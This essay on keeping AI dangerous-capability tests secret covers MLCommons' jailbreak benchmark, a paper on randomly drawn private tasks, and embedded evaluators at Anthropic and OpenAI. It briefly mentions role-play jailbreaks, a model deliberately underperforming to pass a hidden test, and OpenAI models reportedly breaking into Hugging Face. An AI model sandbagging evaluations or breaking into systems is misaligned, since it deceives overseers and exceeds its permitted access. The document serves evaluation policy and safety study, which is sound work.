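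The third party also becomes a target for thieves. METR (formerly ARC Evals), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

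MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, from October 2026, shows what a third party can publish about a test it keeps private. It measures how much more often a model gives unsafe replies when someone disguises a harmful request, for example as role-play. Maple and colleagues report that across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% with disguised ones. MLCommons had decided separately about each part of the evidence:

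| Published | Withheld |
|---|---|
| An overall grade for each model, and how far it worsened under attack | Each model's results by hazard or by type of attack |
| Results for each hazard and type of attack, pooled across the models | The specific attacks and the disguised prompts |
| The marking rules and the marker's error rates | The marker's component models, instructions and thresholds |

MLCommons keeps the withheld evidence, including every prompt, reply and mark, and lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine it under controlled conditions. One member organisation has reviewed the attacks. Allowing this access is much better than asking the public to take the result on trust, although MLCommons still chooses the auditors.

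Maple and colleagues were most cautious about chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. They expect never to publish anything more detailed on this subject than results pooled across all the models. This keeps malicious users from learning which model is easiest to misuse, but regulators can't learn it either unless MLCommons tells them privately.

For other hazards, they plan to publish each model's results once they can include a margin of error. That condition seems right, because the benchmark has only 24 base prompts for each hazard. If a model gave unsafe replies to 3 of the 24 (12.5%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 31%, even if every reply were marked correctly.

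Pooling results across models has the same weakness as other totals, because readers can compare two reports to work out one model's result. Suppose eight models average 20% unsafe replies on weapons, and a later report adds a ninth and gives an average of 22%. If the other results haven't changed, the ninth model's rate must be 9 × 22 − 8 × 20, or 38%. If both averages were rounded to whole percentages, that figure could be off by up to 8.5 points. MLCommons could avoid the problem by changing several of the pooled models at once.

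### Tests that only a government sees

Governments can base tests on classified information and keep the questions from everyone else. The UK AI Safety Institute says its methods are "kept confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed" (quoted by Vidgen and colleagues). The institute tested four leading models for chemical, biological, hacking and agent abilities and published its findings without naming the models, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025).

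Publishing results without naming the models lets the public learn how capable leading models have become without showing attackers which one is most useful. But it puts no public pressure on the company that made that model. Outsiders can't even check the standard used in the US government's classified hacking benchmark.

Governments can most easily justify secrecy for a weapons test whose questions would be classified. Secrecy about general methods is harder to justify, because explaining how an institute chose its experts or calculated its margins of error would help an attacker very little.

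### Drawing a private test at random

Secrecy can also change what a developer chooses to work on. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a test author who doesn't know about every skill that matters to society. Suppose customers care equally about four baking skills (yeast, kneading, flour and ovens), but the author has questions only on yeast and kneading. If the author publishes the list of tested skills, a developer that wants a high score will train its model on those two.

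The author can instead keep the list secret and draw a task from it at random after the developer has finished the model. The developer knows that customers care about all four skills and can't tell which ones the author has thought of, so it has a reason to train on flour and ovens too, even though the author has no way of testing those skills.

Truong and colleagues model this as a game:

1. The author announces how the draw and the scoring will work, but not which tasks are in the pool.
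2. The developer chooses the model that it expects to score best, based on how likely it thinks each task is.
3. The author draws a task, and the developer gets the model's score on it.

They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society if the author is unaware of some tasks. With a secret draw, the loss to society is at most

> 4 × B × D

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. D measures how far the developer's expectations are from society's priorities. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two across all tasks. If the developer expects yeast and kneading with a 35% chance each, and flour and ovens with a 15% chance each, every skill differs by 10 points from society's 25%, so D is 20%.

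If scores can vary by 100 points, the guarantee then allows a loss of up to 80 points. Once D reaches 25%, the theorem guarantees nothing. It therefore supports the general idea much better than it supports any particular test.

Repeating the draw gradually gives the secret away, because in the model the developer sees the tasks after each round. Drawing more tasks makes each score more accurate but reveals the pool sooner. The table assumes that 400 tasks exist and that a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 20 points:

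| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error in the score | Rounds before the guarantee becomes empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 134 |
| 4 | 10 points | 34 |
| 16 | 5 points | 9 |

Truong and colleagues suggest that the test's author keep looking for gaps in it, for example through users' complaints, and add tasks to fill them. They simulated this with eight skills, estimated from 48 AI models' answers to a general exam, and an author who knew of tasks covering only four of them. When the author kept filling gaps, the harm from leaks rose at first and then fell. When the author didn't, the harm kept growing but stayed small throughout the 200 rounds.

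They also give a formula for the best number of tasks to draw. With the table's figures, and if the author replaces a tenth of the mix each round, the answer is about one task. A regulator couldn't base a release decision on a score with an error of 20 points. The number is so low because the formula gives fairly little weight to noise in the score, which may be reasonable for a leaderboard but isn't for a danger threshold.

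The model also makes the strong assumptions that the developer knows about skills the author has missed, thinks the author might test them, and responds rationally. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's beliefs may be impossible to measure.

Their model also treats higher scores as better for society, so a dangerous capability evaluation would have to reverse the scale and give higher scores to AI models that provide less useful help. A developer that didn't know which weapons topics were in the test would then have a reason to remove dangerous abilities across the whole subject. But the theory assumes that scores reflect true ability, so an AI model that deliberately underperformed would score as well as one that lacked the dangerous abilities. If a malicious developer wanted a high score on the original scale, secrecy would encourage it to make its model dangerous in more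 ways.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Moving a leading model to an outside body is difficult, and it is easier for evaluators to go to the developer. In September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish all the relevant evidence because some would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that six METR staff have this access and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR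 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The right to redact can greatly affect what is published. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are missing but can't check the reasoning.

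An earlier exercise, in spring 2026, went more smoothly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies' redactions affected its conclusions, apart from any noted in the report. The subject may explain the difference. The spring exercise looked at whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, while the November one looked at how a company makes progress, which its competitors would very much like to know.

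OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work. They won't study weapons abilities, but the terms would suit a dangerous capability evaluation just as well, because Transluce will judge the quality of tests that the public can't see.

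Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- **Access:** Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read selected internal tests and many records of past runs. They can ask for more, and may publish what they asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- **Staff and money:** OpenAI must approve the staff. It provides equipment and computing, but doesn't pay Transluce.
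- **Redaction:** OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.
- **Full findings:** An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because an unreleased model may be the most dangerous one the company has. The oversight committee will see those results, but the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company.

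Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months and have the right to explain the limits of their work publicly. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they have to tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the access to deepen.

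OpenAI's chief executive had promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says that its access isn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but insists that it doesn't meet the promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

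### What can go wrong with a hidden test

A hidden test may contain broken questions, and outsiders can't find them the way OpenAI found those in SWE-bench Pro. The marking can also be wrong. Maple and colleagues found that their automatic markers tended to label safe replies as unsafe, and readers know this only because MLCommons compared the markers with human raters and published the result. An author who skipped that check could have reported the same scores with more confidence.

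A test can also give a skewed picture even when each question is accurate. Truong and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks overuse multiple choice and neglect many languages and cultures. A weapons test could be skewed in a similar way if the experts behind it all trained in similar laboratories and thought of the same route to harm. Critics can spot a missing route if the questions are public, but not from a total score alone.

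Secrecy also favours the people who have access to the test. The jailbreak benchmark's authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which make AI models. Their expertise probably improves the test, and there is no sign that anyone misused their access. But an engineer who knows which attacks are in a private benchmark could easily give their employer an advantage, even without meaning to. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include a cooling-off period and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Test authors could adopt similar rules and keep anyone who has read the questions from training models for about a year.

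A developer whose model does badly also needs a way to appeal. The test's author could let an independent expert read the questions the model supposedly failed and confirm the marks. This would expose a few items to one more person, but it is worth it to catch a mistake that might wrongly delay a release or, worse, allow one.

### What a report can disclose

Much of what outsiders want to know isn't in the questions. An author can publish most of the following without giving the test away:

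| What to report | What readers can judge | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and number of attempts | Whether weak testing explains a low score | Sometimes a hazardous way of drawing out an ability |
| Number of items and margin of error | Whether a difference could be luck | Almost nothing |
| Scores of experts and novices on the same items | Whether the model's score is alarming | Roughly how hard the items are |
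| How often the marker disagrees with human experts | Whether the marks are reliable | Little, if the marker itself stays private |
| One or two sample items | Whether the test needs reasoning or only recall | Those items |
| Scores with and without safeguards | Whether safety depends on refusals | How much an attacker could gain by removing them |

Human scores are especially useful to publish. A model that gets 60% on a virology test is much more worrying if experts average 40% than if students average 90%. Publishing this comparison reveals nothing about any particular question. The comparison is fair only if the experts have suitable tools and enough time.

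Bowen and colleagues argue for the last row because a single score can't distinguish a model that has no dangerous abilities but readily answers dangerous requests from one that has such abilities but reliably refuses. The first may be safe to release, but its developer isn't ready for a more capable successor. The second may be acceptable on a company's own servers, but its weights aren't safe to publish, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away.

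A review of company reports in early 2025 found that few gave both scores. OpenAI's report on its o1 model came closest to what the reviewers wanted. Meta summed up its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that didn't say whether the model had its safeguards on. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused. Those models are long out of date, but reports on newer ones could easily contain the same ambiguities.

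Bowen and colleagues propose that companies tell the public at least whether a model crossed each danger threshold, and give approved government bodies the detailed methods and results. The AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard, AEF-1, for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it in its report on OpenAI.

The law has moved partly in this direction. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they generally have to describe the kind of material they removed and why. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to send detailed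 reports on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, and to publish summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risks. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires companies to publish their test questions.
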